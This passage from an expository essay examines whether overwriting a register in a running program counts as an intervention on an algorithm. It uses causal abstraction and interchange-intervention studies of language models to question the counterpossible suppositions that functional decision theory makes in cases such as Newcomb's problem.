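# Overwriting a running computation and supposing a different value for a mathematical function

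## Functions, programs and runs: the example of two calculators

A running computer program is a physical process, so someone with access to the machine can halt it midway, overwrite a register (one of the small stores that hold the numbers a processor is working on) and let it run on to a different output. Nobody can halt or overwrite the mathematical function that the program computes, such as multiplication, which assigns a product to every pair of numbers. Yet according to the logical decision theories, a family of theories of rational choice, an agent should weigh its options by supposing that the mathematical function its own decision-making computes has a value that it does not have. Philosophers of computation have worked out in some detail when a physical change to a machine counts as a change to the algorithm it runs, but it is an open question whether their work gives any support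 to the decision theorists' supposition.

A simple case contains most of the difficulty. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Each will multiply 678 by 987 and display the result at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, and they are too far apart for any signal, even at the speed of light, to pass between them in time. Beforehand an onlooker travels to both devices and inspects them transistor by transistor. She satisfies herself that each is about to carry out a multiplication and that each holds the numbers 678 and 987. She does not do the multiplication herself. Someone trustworthy tells her that the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and since she has nothing to favour one over the other, she gives each a probability of one half. (The answer is 669186.)

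Some statisticians would object that the product is a fixed number, so it makes no sense to speak of its probability. Yudkowsky replies with a choice between two gambles. In one, the onlooker dies if the product is 669186, and in the other, she dies unless a fair coin lands heads four times in a row. Any sensible person who has not done the multiplication takes the first gamble, and so treats her ignorance of a fixed number much as she would treat her ignorance of how a coin will land.

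### What the two calculators have in common

The natural description of both devices as doing "the same calculation" can refer to several different things. A *mathematical function* is a fixed assignment of outputs to inputs. Multiplication, for example, has the value 669186 at the pair 678 and 987. This value does not depend on any device, and it could not have been different.

An *algorithm* is a procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. Yudkowsky describes it as a template, such as "multiply by X", whose output varies with X and the input. When X is set to 987 and the input is 678, the template becomes a *fully specified computation*, which has nothing left to vary and therefore a single output. He insists on the distinction because an algorithm can give different outputs in Mongolia and on Neptune if the inputs differ, while a fully specified computation must give the same output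 in both places.

The function does not specify how its value is computed. Long multiplication forms three partial products, 4746, 54240 and 610200, and adds them. Adding 678 to itself repeatedly gives the same number in many more steps. In a story that Yudkowsky retells, the young Gauss was made to add up the numbers from 1 to 100 as a punishment and immediately saw that the total was 5050, without adding them one by one. For many purposes such differences do not matter. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, represents an agent's decision algorithm as a function, but notes that one may sometimes want a finer notion on which different algorithms can share all their inputs and outputs. The finer notion matters when someone overwrites a register. A technician who wants to change the partial product for the tens digit needs a device that does long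 multiplication, because repeated addition has no step with that role.

A *program* is a set of instructions that a device may or may not be running. The two calculators may be of different makes, and different programs can compute the same function. Which program a device runs is a contingent physical fact, which the onlooker had to establish by looking at transistors. What makes it true that a device runs a particular program is a separate philosophical question. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, answer it using causal abstraction, a relation that requires changes to the physical parts to correspond to changes to the steps of the algorithm.

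An *instance*, finally, is one physical run of a program, on one device at one time. The Mongolian calculator's run on Tuesday is one instance, and if it repeats the multiplication on Wednesday, that is another. An instance can go wrong because the program has a bug, the battery fails, or a cosmic ray strikes the circuit and puts a wrong digit on the screen, but none of these faults changes the value of the function.

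### Setting a variable

To say what would change if one thing were different, we need to know what depends on what. A *structural causal model* describes these dependencies with a set of variables and an equation for each, which gives its value in terms of other variables and of background factors that the model leaves out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces the approach to the statistics of the 1920s, and especially to the American biologist Sewall Wright. The version relevant to the calculators is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's.

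Yudkowsky introduces Pearl's method with the example of a slippery sidewalk. The season affects whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on. Rain and the sprinkler affect whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness affects whether it is slippery. The equations for these variables work in one direction only, like assignments in a programming language. The equation for wetness takes rain as an input and may not be rearranged into an equation for rain.

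An *intervention* on a variable sets its value directly, in place of its own equation, and lets the later variables respond. Pouring water on the sidewalk, written do(WETNESS = wet), replaces the equation for wetness with the constant "wet" and leaves every other equation unchanged. The sidewalk becomes more slippery, but the probability of rain stays the same. Someone who merely *sees* a wet sidewalk has learned something about the weather and should raise her probability of rain. Salamon (2009), in *Decision theory*, calls the operation "surgery", a fitting name because it cuts a variable off from whatever normally determines it.

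On the modern view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, an intervention is a suitably exogenous causal process, meaning one that comes from outside the system under study, and it has no essential connection with human action. A cosmic ray can therefore intervene on a calculator by changing its display, just as an engineer can.

### Why the model needs a node for the answer

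Yudkowsky models the calculators with six variables:

```
F   = f1(u1)           the factory that built both calculators
C_M = f2(F)            physical state of the calculator in Mongolia
C_N = f3(F)            physical state of the calculator on Neptune
O_P = f4(u4)           output of the computation 678 × 987
O_M = f5(O_P, C_M)     number on the Mongolian display
O_N = f6(O_P, C_N)     number on the Neptunian display
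```

The terms u1 and u4 cover whatever the onlooker does not know that bears on F and on O_P. Five of the variables describe physical things that one could, with some trouble, go and look at. O_P is the odd one out. It is a *logical node*: a variable in someone's model that stands for the output of a mathematical function, in this case the output of multiplication at one pair of inputs. (The P is for "Platonic".)

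The reason for including it is the onlooker's uncertainty, which a comparison with dice illustrates. Suppose that someone rolls a die, seals two copies of the result in envelopes, and sends one to Mongolia and one to Neptune. At each place a helper rolls another die and adds it to the number in the envelope. The two totals are correlated. A total of 10 in Mongolia means that the envelope holds at least a 4, so the total on Neptune is at least 5. The correlation disappears for anyone who knows the number in the envelope, because the Mongolian total then gives no further information about the Neptunian one, and so knowledge of the shared cause *screens off* each total from the other.

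Causal models depend on this behaviour. Their background terms must be statistically independent of one another (Pearl's Markov condition), so if two variables are correlated, either one must affect the other in the model or something else in the model must affect both.

The onlooker has already inspected both calculators, C_M and C_N, completely, and she has no shared physical history left to discover. Without O_P in the model, the two displays would therefore have to be independent. She would give probability one half to 669186 in Mongolia and one half to 669168 on Neptune, and so one quarter to seeing both. But if she trusts the devices, she should give that combination probability zero.

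Yudkowsky restates the point as bets. The onlooker might pay $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Mongolia shows 669186, and another $1 for a ticket that pays $10 if Neptune shows 669168. She would not pay ten cents for a ticket that pays $100 if *both* happen, although if the two displays were independent, the probability would be one quarter and the ticket would be worth $25. She would pay $2 for a ticket that pays $2.10 if *at least one* happens, because exactly one of them will. Under independence that ticket would be worth about $1.58, and she should turn it down. A model that includes O_P gives the correct probabilities, which are one half that both displays show 669186, one half that both show 669168, and zero that they differ.

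*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two calculators on different sides of the universe, one built by humans and the other by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently. A sensible person would still bet on the two displays agreeing, even though the calculators share no factory or other relevant history.

So the node O_P is useful in the model. Yudkowsky claims that *uncertainty* about a computation behaves like a cause. It produces correlations, and it also screens off. Once the onlooker has worked out O_P on paper, or read it from a third calculator, any remaining doubts about the two displays (a stray burst of radiation, say) are independent of each other. Yudkowsky does not claim that computations have a Platonic existence, and he warns against reading the model to mean that the product of 678 and 987 physically lights up a screen in Mongolia. Someone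 who saw at once everything that follows from her beliefs would not need O_P, because she could tell from the transistors what the screen would show.

The physical state of a working calculator is enough to determine its display, and no part of the circuit takes O_P as an input. The equation O_M = f5(O_P, C_M) is therefore a summary suited to someone who knows the circuit but has not done the multiplication, rather than a law of electronics.

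In the discussion under *Decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov objected even to this modest use of the node, comparing "platonic computation" to phlogiston. He argued that two plants are similar because someone compares them and finds that they match, and that nobody needs a third, ideal plant of which both are copies. Two processes in two heads can likewise be compared directly. I doubt that the objection has much force against O_P as a bookkeeping device, since the bets come out right whatever one thinks about ideal plants. It has more force against proposals to intervene on O_P.

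### Changing one display and changing both

The intervention do(O_M = 669168) replaces the equation for O_M with a constant. It leaves O_P, C_N and the equation for O_N unchanged, so the display on Neptune still shows 669186. A technician can carry out this intervention by rewiring the Mongolian display to swap its last two digits. A scribe who copies down what that display shows, as a scribe in Paris does in an example from Yudkowsky and Soares, will then write 669168. This does not contradict arithmetic, because a display matches the product only while the device works properly, and this device no longer does.

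The onlooker still has not done the multiplication. If she saw 669168 on an untouched calculator in Mongolia, she would become certain that the calculator on Neptune showed it too. But if she knows that the technician put the number there, she learns nothing about the calculator on Neptune, and her probability that it shows 669168 should stay at one half.

On paper, do(O_P = 669168) works in the same way. A constant replaces the equation for O_P, and the equations for O_M and O_N stay. Both displays then show 669168, as does any other working calculator added to the model and set to this multiplication. But the technician cannot change O_P with a soldering iron. He could travel to Neptune and rewire the second display as well, and the two screens would then show the same numbers as under do(O_P = 669168). But he would have carried out do(O_M = 669168) and do(O_N = 669168), so a third calculator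 that he had left alone would still show 669186.

The notation does not mark this difference, and an onlooker who does not know the answer can easily miss it. No other variable in the model feeds into O_P, so setting O_P to a value gives the same probabilities for the displays as learning that it has that value. She can therefore read do(O_P = 669168) as the harmless question of what to expect if the answer turns out to be 669168.

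Once she has done the multiplication, that reading no longer works, because she now gives O_P = 669168 probability zero, and the usual definition of conditional probability is undefined when the condition has probability zero. The do operation still gives the result that both displays show 669168. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) face the same problem in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* when they ask how to calculate expected utility given that an algorithm outputs something it does not output.

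### Supposing the impossible

A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if something false were true. When the supposition could not have been true, philosophers call the conditional a *counterpossible*. "If the Mongolian display had shown 669168, the scribe would have written 669168" is an ordinary counterfactual. "If 678 × 987 had been 669168, both displays would have shown 669168" is a counterpossible. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point with 6288 + 1048, which equals 7336 in every possible world.

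The wording of a supposition can leave unclear which of the two it is. An example is "if the function that the Mongolian calculator computes had a different value at 678 and 987". If "the function that the Mongolian calculator computes" refers to the function that the device actually computes, which is multiplication, the supposition is impossible. If it refers to whatever function the device would compute in the imagined situation, the supposition is only that somebody had installed a different program. Kocurek draws the same distinction for agents and their algorithms.

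Some counterpossibles seem intelligible. Soares and Fallenstein mention the hypothesis that P = NP, roughly that a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. We can imagine how the cryptography that protects the internet would fail if P equaled NP, and this would still seem to make sense after a proof that P and NP differ. But they also ask which laws of logic an algorithm would violate by giving an output other than the one it actually gives, and how that violation would affect other algorithms. They are not sure that these questions have any meaning.

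The calculators show why one might share that doubt. Under do(O_P = 669168), the transistors in Mongolia are in exactly the state that the onlooker inspected, and the ordinary physics of the circuit leads from that state to 669186. The display can show 669168 only if something in this process changes. Perhaps one of the three partial products is different, or they add up differently, or the circuit stops obeying the laws that govern every other circuit. The six equations give the final number but don't specify how the circuit produces it.

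Decision theorists want to suppose a different output for a function because a deterministic agent resembles a calculator. Given its beliefs and goals, its decision procedure has a single output. Yudkowsky accepts that every option such an agent considers, except the one it ends up taking, is logically impossible, though the agent does not yet know which ones are. He imagines a causal decision theorist, who evaluates an action by its physical effects, proposing a different test in which some outside force reaches in and presses the other button. That intervention is like altering a calculator with a soldering iron. Under functional decision theory, the agent instead considers different outputs of the function itself. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, base this on the idea that different implementations of one function agree for logical rather than causal reasons.

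The operation on the display, do(O_M = 669168), is legitimate because a physical act carries it out and anyone can check the result by looking at the two screens. The operation on O_P, do(O_P = 669168), follows the same formal rule, but no act carries it out and nobody could confirm it by looking at a screen. Does the legitimacy of the first operation extend to the second?

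## How overwriting a register carries out an intervention on an algorithm

The steps of an algorithm are harder to point to than the Mongolian display that the technician rewires. Suppose a small processor runs a program that adds three numbers. It adds the first two, stores the result in a register R, adds the third number to whatever R holds, and writes the total to an output register. Given 2, 3 and 4, it puts 5 into R and outputs 9. Physically, R is a row of four circuits, each holding a 0 or a 1, and the pattern for 5 is 0101. An engineer halts the processor after the first addition, rewrites R as 0111 and lets the run continue. She has certainly changed a voltage. A programmer would say that she has also changed the running sum from 5 to 7, but this is a claim about the algorithm and needs justification.

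### Two maps and a condition

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) defines when a coarse causal model correctly summarizes a detailed one. One of its examples is the relation between the bits in a computer's memory and the assembly code the hardware runs.

For the processor, the detailed model L has a variable for every bit: four for each of the three input registers, four for R and four for the output register. It may have others for such things as the supply voltage. The wiring determines its equations. The coarse model H has only five variables, namely the inputs X, Y and Z, the running sum S and the total T:

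```
S = X + Y
T = S + Z
```

An *alignment* connects H to L. It assigns the variables of H non-overlapping sets of variables in L, and gives a rule for reading each H variable's value from the bits in its set. Here it assigns S the four bits of R and reads them as a binary number, so 0101 means S = 5. The alignment ignores the remainder of L, which includes the supply voltage.

Two maps follow from the alignment. The map τ turns a complete state of the machine into a state of H by applying all the reading rules at once. The map ω turns physical interventions into abstract ones, so that "set R to 0111" becomes do(S = 7). Neither map has to cover everything. Some physical states may have no reading, and ω covers only those interventions that set all the bits belonging to a variable of H. The model H is a *constructive abstraction* of L if the following holds for every physical intervention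 i that ω covers:

```
τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))
```

L_i is the physical model after the intervention, and Solve gives the resulting values of all the model's variables. On the left-hand side, we overwrite the bits, let the machine run and translate the result into abstract terms. On the right-hand side, we translate the overwrite into abstract terms first and then work out its consequences in H, without looking at the machine again. The two results must be the same.

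The engineer's overwrite gives the same value of T as the intervention on H. If she sets R to 0111, the processor adds 0100 (the third input, 4), and the output register then holds 1011, which represents T = 11. In H, do(S = 7) replaces the equation S = X + Y with S = 7, and the remaining equation gives T = 7 + 4 = 11.

A single match of this kind proves little, since it could be accidental. The condition applies to every intervention that ω covers, including those that change the inputs or several registers at once. Geiger and colleagues also require that ω map at least one intervention on the machine to each intervention on H. Otherwise, someone could defend a bad summary by excluding from ω every overwrite that contradicts it.

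Even the little processor fails the test if we ignore overflow. When the engineer writes 1100 into R, the corresponding intervention on H, do(S = 12), gives a total of 16. But 16 takes five binary digits and the output register holds only four, so the machine drops the leading 1 and outputs 0. We can repair H by making its addition wrap around at 16, or by limiting its variables to values whose total stays below 16. Beckers and Halpern (2018) accept a similar repair in *Abstracting Causal Models*. They describe two models that do not match if every intervention on the coarse model must have a counterpart, but that match well enough to be useful if certain low-level interventions are excluded.

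The engineer could also change 0101 to 0111 by setting only the second bit from the right to 1, since the patterns differ only in that bit. This has the same effect in this run, but it is a different operation from setting R to 0111, because its result depends on what R already holds. If the first two inputs were 4 and 4, it would change 8 to 10, and if they were 1 and 2, it would leave 3 as it was. No intervention of the form do(S = s) behaves like this, so ω does not cover it.

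Geiger and colleagues generalize interventions to *interventionals*, which replace a variable's equation with a new one that may depend on the old one. One of their examples fixes a single decimal digit of a number and lets the machine compute the others as usual. Setting one bit of R is the binary version of this. *Flipping* a bit, as a cosmic ray might, differs from an ordinary intervention in that a second flip undoes the first instead of overriding it.

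### When the same overwrite changes nothing in the algorithm

Processors often keep a second copy of a number for later use. Suppose that this processor writes the running sum into both R and another register, R2, and that the final addition reads R2. The engineer overwrites R with 0111 as before. R2 still holds 0101, so the machine outputs 9.

Has she carried out do(S = 7)? If the alignment gives S only the bits of R, ω translates her overwrite into do(S = 7), H predicts 11, and the condition fails. We can't fix the mismatch by calling her act a double intervention, do(S = 7, T = 9), to match the final contents of the two registers. ω works variable by variable, so it can translate an overwrite of R only into an intervention on S. The double intervention would also fail on other inputs. If the third number were 6, the machine would output 11, but do(T = 9) would keep the total at 9.

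We could instead assign both registers to S. Then the engineer has overwritten only half of S's bits, and ω does not cover what she did. The resulting state, with 7 in one register and 5 in the other, does not naturally correspond to any value of S. Or we could assign only the bits of R2 to S. Then H is a good summary of the machine, R is part of the ignored remainder, and the running sum was 5 throughout.

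So on this machine, her overwrite does not carry out an intervention on the algorithm. To set S to 7, she would have to overwrite R2, or write 0111 into both registers if both hold S. (If one variable can stand for every copy, a further question is whether the two registers could belong to different devices.) She writes the same pattern with the same intention on both machines, but the rest of the circuit uses R differently.

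### The output of the run and the value of the function

On the machine without the second copy, the overwrite works and the run outputs 11. The program computes the function f(x, y, z) = x + y + z, and f(2, 3, 4) is still 9.

Under do(S = 7), H ignores its first two inputs and adds 7 to the third, so it computes g(x, y, z) = 7 + z. The value of g at (2, 3, 4) is 11, as it was before the intervention. The engineer has made a machine that normally computes f compute g for one run, without changing any value of either function.

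The running sum is not part of f. A program that adds 3 and 4 first and then 2 also computes f, but it has no step where an engineer could carry out do(S = 7), just as repeated addition has no partial products to change. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues count Turing machines, Python programs and neural networks as computational models, because we can divide them into variables and define an intervention on each. They exclude recursive functions, a mathematical way of characterising what is computable, because these specify only which outputs go with which inputs.

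The same is true of T, the variable of H that normally equals f(X, Y, Z). T is the total that this machine reaches in this run, and the engineer can carry out do(T = 11) by overwriting the output register. The intervention sets aside the equation T = f(X, Y, Z) for this run, but the equation still holds in every run that nobody interferes with.

### Counterfactuals about running programs

"If R had held 7 after the first addition, the program would have output 11" is a counterfactual about a program, and a small literature covers what makes such sentences true. *On the Conditional Logic of Simulation Models* (Ibeling and Icard, 2018) builds on Icard's earlier paper *From Programs to Causal Models* and starts from a program that simulates the situation. To evaluate "if A were the case, B would be the case", we intervene on the program so that A holds, let it run, and check whether B holds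 at the end.

Ibeling (2018) reports in *Causal Modeling with Probabilistic Simulation Models* that the logic of this approach has a sound and complete set of axioms. This means that the conditionals that follow from the axioms are exactly the ones that are true of all such programs. Ibeling also extends the framework to programs that make random choices, so that one can ask how probable it is that the output would have been 11.

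For a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape, Geiger and colleagues take the cells of the tape as the variables. Intervening on a cell means holding it at a value and blocking the machine from rewriting it. The engineer wrote to R once but didn't hold it there. This makes no difference in her program, because nothing writes to R after the first addition. But suppose the program reused R, storing the total there and then outputting its contents. Holding R at 7 for the whole run would make the output 7, whereas overwriting it with 7 once, between the two additions, would make the output 11.

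The remedy is to use one variable for the contents of R after the first addition and another for its contents after the second, and to intervene only on the earlier one. Her timing matters for the same reason. The original machine still outputs 9 if she overwrites R before the first addition has finished, because the program then writes 5 over her 7. It also outputs 9 if she overwrites R after the second addition has read it, because that addition uses the 5.

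The antecedents of these conditionals are possible. R can hold 0111, and does whenever the first two inputs add up to 7. Whether the conditional about R is true depends on which program is running, and it is false for the machine that reads its sum from R2. "If f(2, 3, 4) had been 11" is not a supposition about any register, and the method of intervening on a program and letting it run does not specify how to evaluate it.

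### Copying a value from another run

The engineer knew that 0111 means 7 because the chip's designers had chosen binary notation. Nobody chooses the notation for a neural network. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the outputs are good, and if the network keeps a running sum anywhere, there is no documentation of where it is stored or how it is encoded.

An *interchange intervention* copies the pattern from another run in which the sum is 7, so we do not need to know the code for 7. We first run the program on a *source* input such as (6, 1, 0), for which S = 7 according to H, and record the pattern in R after the first addition. Then we run the program on the *base* input (2, 3, 4), halt it at the same point, copy the recorded pattern into R, and let the program finish. If R holds the running sum, the output will be 11.

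Such runs can also supply the reading rule. The pattern R holds on the source input is read as 7 because S is 7 on that input. If the same pattern appears on inputs with different sums, the rule assigns it more than one value, and H is not an abstraction of the machine under that alignment.

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues work through a complete example with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. The input is four shapes, each a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The network should answer "true" if the first two shapes match and the last two also match, or if neither pair matches, and "false" otherwise. The obvious algorithm compares the first two shapes, compares the last two, and then compares the two results. Given two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, it answers "false". If we replace the result for the second pair with the one from an input that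 ends in two triangles, the answer should change to "true", and the network's answer does change.

The 81 possible inputs give 6,561 combinations of base and source for changing one of the verdicts, and 531,441 for changing both from separate sources. The network's output matches the algorithm's in every case. For networks that do less well, the usual measure is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the proportion of swaps after which the network gives the output that the algorithm predicts.

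The method can miss faults because it tests only states that the system reaches by itself. If nobody gave the processor a number above 4, R would never hold more than 8 and no total would exceed 12, even after a swap, so the interchange tests would not find the fault at 16.

### A language model that adds months as numbers

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, used interchange interventions to find out how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model gets 82% of such questions about months right when the offset is at most a year, 92% of similar questions about weekdays and 97% of those about hours. Feucht and colleagues found that it treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14, and only later converts 14 into February. Earlier work had found that language models represent the months in a circle, which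 suggested that the model might instead move six places around it.

At each layer, a network like this represents each piece of the text as a list of thousands of numbers, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A quantity such as "the starting month" may be spread over many of these numbers, as a direction in the space, rather than stored in a single one. The researchers therefore used *distributed alignment search*, which keeps the network's weights fixed and learns which few directions to copy from one run to another so that the outputs match what the abstract algorithm predicts. They needed 8 directions for months and weekdays and 16 for hours and plain addition.

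In one test, the base question asked for the month two months after April, and the source question asked for the month six months after October. Copying the starting month from the source to the base should produce December, two months after October. On questions about months, weekdays and hours, such swaps succeeded more than 95% of the time when made just before a particular block of neurons in layer 18. Just after that block, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 points, while swaps of the answer began to succeed, with accuracy reaching 100%. This suggests that the block combines the two inputs into one result.

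To identify the intermediate result, the researchers copied the model's internal state from questions about months into plain addition prompts. If the model computes 14 before answering "February", copying that state into a prompt such as "2 + 3 =" should make it continue with 14. The model gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month. The states for 9 and 21 also produced different numbers, although both sums lead to September. The copied state produced the correct sum 63% of the time even when the model had answered the question about months wrongly, as it did for twenty months after October, where the sum is 30. Copying in the other direction, from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, made the model answer "February" about as reliably as it normally answers such questions.

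This is the same overwrite the engineer performs, but on a machine that nobody designed. The running sum is the abstract variable, the directions in layer 18 are the register, and the pattern written into them comes from a source run. When the model then completes "2 + 3 =" with 14, the overwrite has changed the output of this run but not the value of 2 + 3.

Constructive abstraction requires agreement every time, however, and 60% is far short of that. The figure also counts as successes answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need to represent the hundreds digit when it works with months, since the sums are small. If that is right, the copied state doesn't set the hundreds digit, much as overwriting three of R's four bits would leave the fourth unchanged. The result supports only an approximate abstraction, for one model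 and a few kinds of question.

Other searches of this kind have failed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to find the carry in column addition. The test used pairs of four-digit problems that differed in whether a 1 was carried into the tens or hundreds column, and a swap succeeded only if exactly the right digit of the answer changed. On problems held back from the search, swaps succeeded 1.6% of the time in one version of the model and 12.5% in another. Either those models do not store the carry where the researchers looked, or the method could not pick it out. In either case, the low rates show that a search with limited means can fail, which makes the successful searches somewhat stronger evidence.

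### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

How strong the agreement condition is depends on which maps we allow. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then almost any physical system implements almost any computation. A common reply was to require that the mapping also respect cause and effect, as the agreement condition does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that this requirement is not enough by itself.

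Their target is the step in which researchers redescribe a network's internal states before aligning them with an algorithm. Feucht and colleagues, for instance, considered only flat subspaces, the kind that we can find by rotating the axes of the space. Nothing in the definition of abstraction requires this restriction. Sutter and colleagues prove that if we allow any reversible redescription, however convoluted, then any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs the task, given some mild conditions. The main ones are that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer has some state leading to each possible output, and that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order. (The result concerns abstraction tested by interchange interventions, which is what researchers use in practice.)

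Suppose a machine stores the numbers 2, 3 and 4 and looks up their total in a giant table, without adding anything or keeping a running sum. We can redescribe its memory as holding the sum of the first two numbers (5), the first number (2) and the third number (4). No information is lost, since the second number is the sum minus the first. Setting this "running sum" S to 7 while leaving the other two entries alone means replacing the 3 in the actual memory with a 5. The machine then looks up 2, 5 and 4 and outputs 11, the same output as a program that adds in two steps gives under do(S = 7). If the arithmetic wraps around, the match holds for every value, so the table passes as an implementation of that program.

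The experiments support the theorem. Using flexible non-linear maps, Sutter and colleagues got over 80% interchange accuracy on the two-pair task from networks that had random weights and had learned nothing. They also tested language models on sentences that introduce two people, say Juana and Kristi, and stop just before naming the person Kristi gives something to, so the right continuation is "Juana". Interchange accuracy was 100% for models with random weights, which cannot have worked out who was giving what to whom.

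One reply is already in the paper. By the theorem, a suitable map exists, but the map in the proof depends on complete knowledge of the network and its inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare this dependence to an extreme form of overfitting. A map that captures how a network works should also succeed on inputs that weren't used to find it. When the researchers trained the map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, accuracy was low. For one algorithm, which only copies the first input before answering, even the non-linear maps stayed at around 50% accuracy, although a perfect map should exist in principle.

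In their philosophical paper, Geiger and colleagues accept the conclusion but deny that it does much harm. If implementation means having a map of the system that lets us control it in a modular way, then the convoluted maps qualify, because they show which physical change will produce which result. But these maps lack explanatory value. We usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than to explain a fixed list of behaviours in a single system. An algorithm helps with that only if the system will treat new cases in the same way. For example, a child who has really learned to compare two pairs of shapes should cope when the shapes are replaced with arrows that point up or down.

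This seems right, but it makes the claim that the engineer changed *the* algorithm depend partly on what we want to predict. Two people with different purposes could disagree about that claim without either being wrong about the machine.

The other obvious reply, to allow only simple maps such as linear ones, would not exclude the machine with the table, since the redescription there used only addition and subtraction. The same problem occurs in real networks. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) return to the carry in *Parasite Features*, this time in two-digit addition by Llama-3.1-8B. The sum 27 + 64 is 91, with a carry from the units column, while 18 + 11 has no carry. If we copy the "no carry" from the second problem into the first, the model should output 81. Pure rotations did not achieve this, but a slightly more flexible linear map did.

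The map had joined two unrelated directions in the network's space. The first separates problems with a carry from problems without one, and movement along the second changes the answer by 10. The map used the difference along the first direction to push the network along the second, although the network does not seem to connect them without the intervention. Sutter and colleagues call the result a *parasite feature*. With the same method, they could make the "carry" change the answer by amounts other than 10, which no genuine carry would do.

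Deleting the two dimensions that the map had found lowered the model's addition accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. If the model needed them for carrying, its accuracy should have fallen much further. This is strong evidence that the model does its carrying elsewhere, but not proof, because language models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

The month experiment looks better by this standard. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block, that write to the directions holding the sum. Switching these off cut accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the block cut it only to 86%. Deleting neurons is not quite the same test as deleting directions, and *Parasite Features* includes a proof that rotations can also produce parasites under stricter conditions. Still, the sum is hard to dismiss as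 an artefact of the map, because the model needs it and it carries over from months to plain numbers.

The case for reading the engineer's register as the running sum is stronger still. The chip's designers chose binary notation before anyone overwrote anything, the same notation works for untried inputs, and the program cannot finish its addition without R. The objection from unrestricted maps therefore barely weakens the claim that she set the running sum to 7. It matters more for systems that nobody designed, including brains, where it may be unclear which algorithm an intervention has changed. But even the most permissive map only adds to the algorithms that a run counts as carrying out. To intervene on any of them, someone still has to change the state of a particular machine during a particular run, and f(2, 3, 4) is not a state of any machine.

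## The view that a decision requires supposing a different output of the function

Defenders of logical decision theory agree that rewriting a register cannot change f(2, 3, 4). But they argue that a decision maker must suppose that her own decision function has a different value, because someone may already have acted on a prediction of the function's output. Their main example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

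An agent can take two boxes, A and B, or only box B. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque. A predictor who has been right about such choices 99% of the time put $1,000,000 in box B if the prediction was that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Nothing can now change what the boxes contain, so taking both seems to gain the agent an extra $1,000 whatever is in box B. Yet people who take only box B usually leave with $1,000,000, and people who take both usually leave with $1,000.

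### The prediction as a second calculator

Yudkowsky describes a way to set up the problem using Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer and can therefore be copied exactly. At 7 a.m. experimenters copy Andy and his surroundings, run the copy until it chooses, and fill box B or leave it empty depending on its choice. At 8 a.m. the original Andy chooses. By then the copy has finished running, so nothing he does can affect it. But unless the hardware fails, Andy must make the same choice as his copy, just as the calculators in Mongolia and on Neptune must give the same answer.

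An observer who has examined Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., but has not worked out what he will do, is like the onlooker who inspected the calculators. She expects Andy and his copy to make the same choice, so Yudkowsky again adds a logical node, here for the output of Andy's decision computation, with arrows to both choices. So far this is a claim about what to believe, and Yudkowsky stresses that someone could accept the diagram and reject his theory of choice.

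When a causal decision theorist sees another player take only box B, he expects it to contain a million dollars. When his own turn comes, he evaluates his options as if the contents of the box had nothing to do with his choice. Yudkowsky asks why he should treat himself as a special case, and gives an example in which doing so can lose him money. Suppose that the predictor filled box B for 63 of the last 100 players, and that the causal decision theorist, still undecided, gives a 63% probability to its being full. A third button takes both boxes and also stakes $100 on a bet that pays $500 if box B is full. He expects the bet to gain him $215 on average. But anyone who presses the button is taking both boxes, so box B is almost certainly empty and he will almost certainly lose his stake.

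He can avoid the loss if he first predicts his own decision and lowers his probability to match. Levinstein and Soares discuss procedures of this kind by the philosophers James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, in which an agent revises her beliefs about her own choice until they settle. So the third button shows that a causal decision theorist may need to know what he will choose before he can choose well, but it does not refute causal decision theory.

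### One equation for the act and one for the function

Yudkowsky and Soares treat both theories as instructions for maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. They differ in how the agent should imagine the scenario in which she takes a given action. In both, the agent has a probability distribution P, a graph G that shows what depends on what, and a set of observations x. V is the value of the outcome to her, and E is the weighted average.

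```
CDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes  E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)
FDT(P, G, x) = the action a that maximizes  E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))
```

In the equation for causal decision theory (CDT), the agent sets the variable ACT, which stands for what her body does. In the equation for functional decision theory (FDT), she sets a logical node. The expression FDT(P, G, x) has two roles in this equation. To the left of the equals sign, it is the action the agent takes. Inside the do operator, it names a variable in her model, D for short, which stands for the output of the calculation she is carrying out.

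A calculation can contain a variable for its own result without being circular. The agent only needs a name for the result, and she can have that before she knows what the result is. A theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build programs that contain and manipulate accurate descriptions of themselves.

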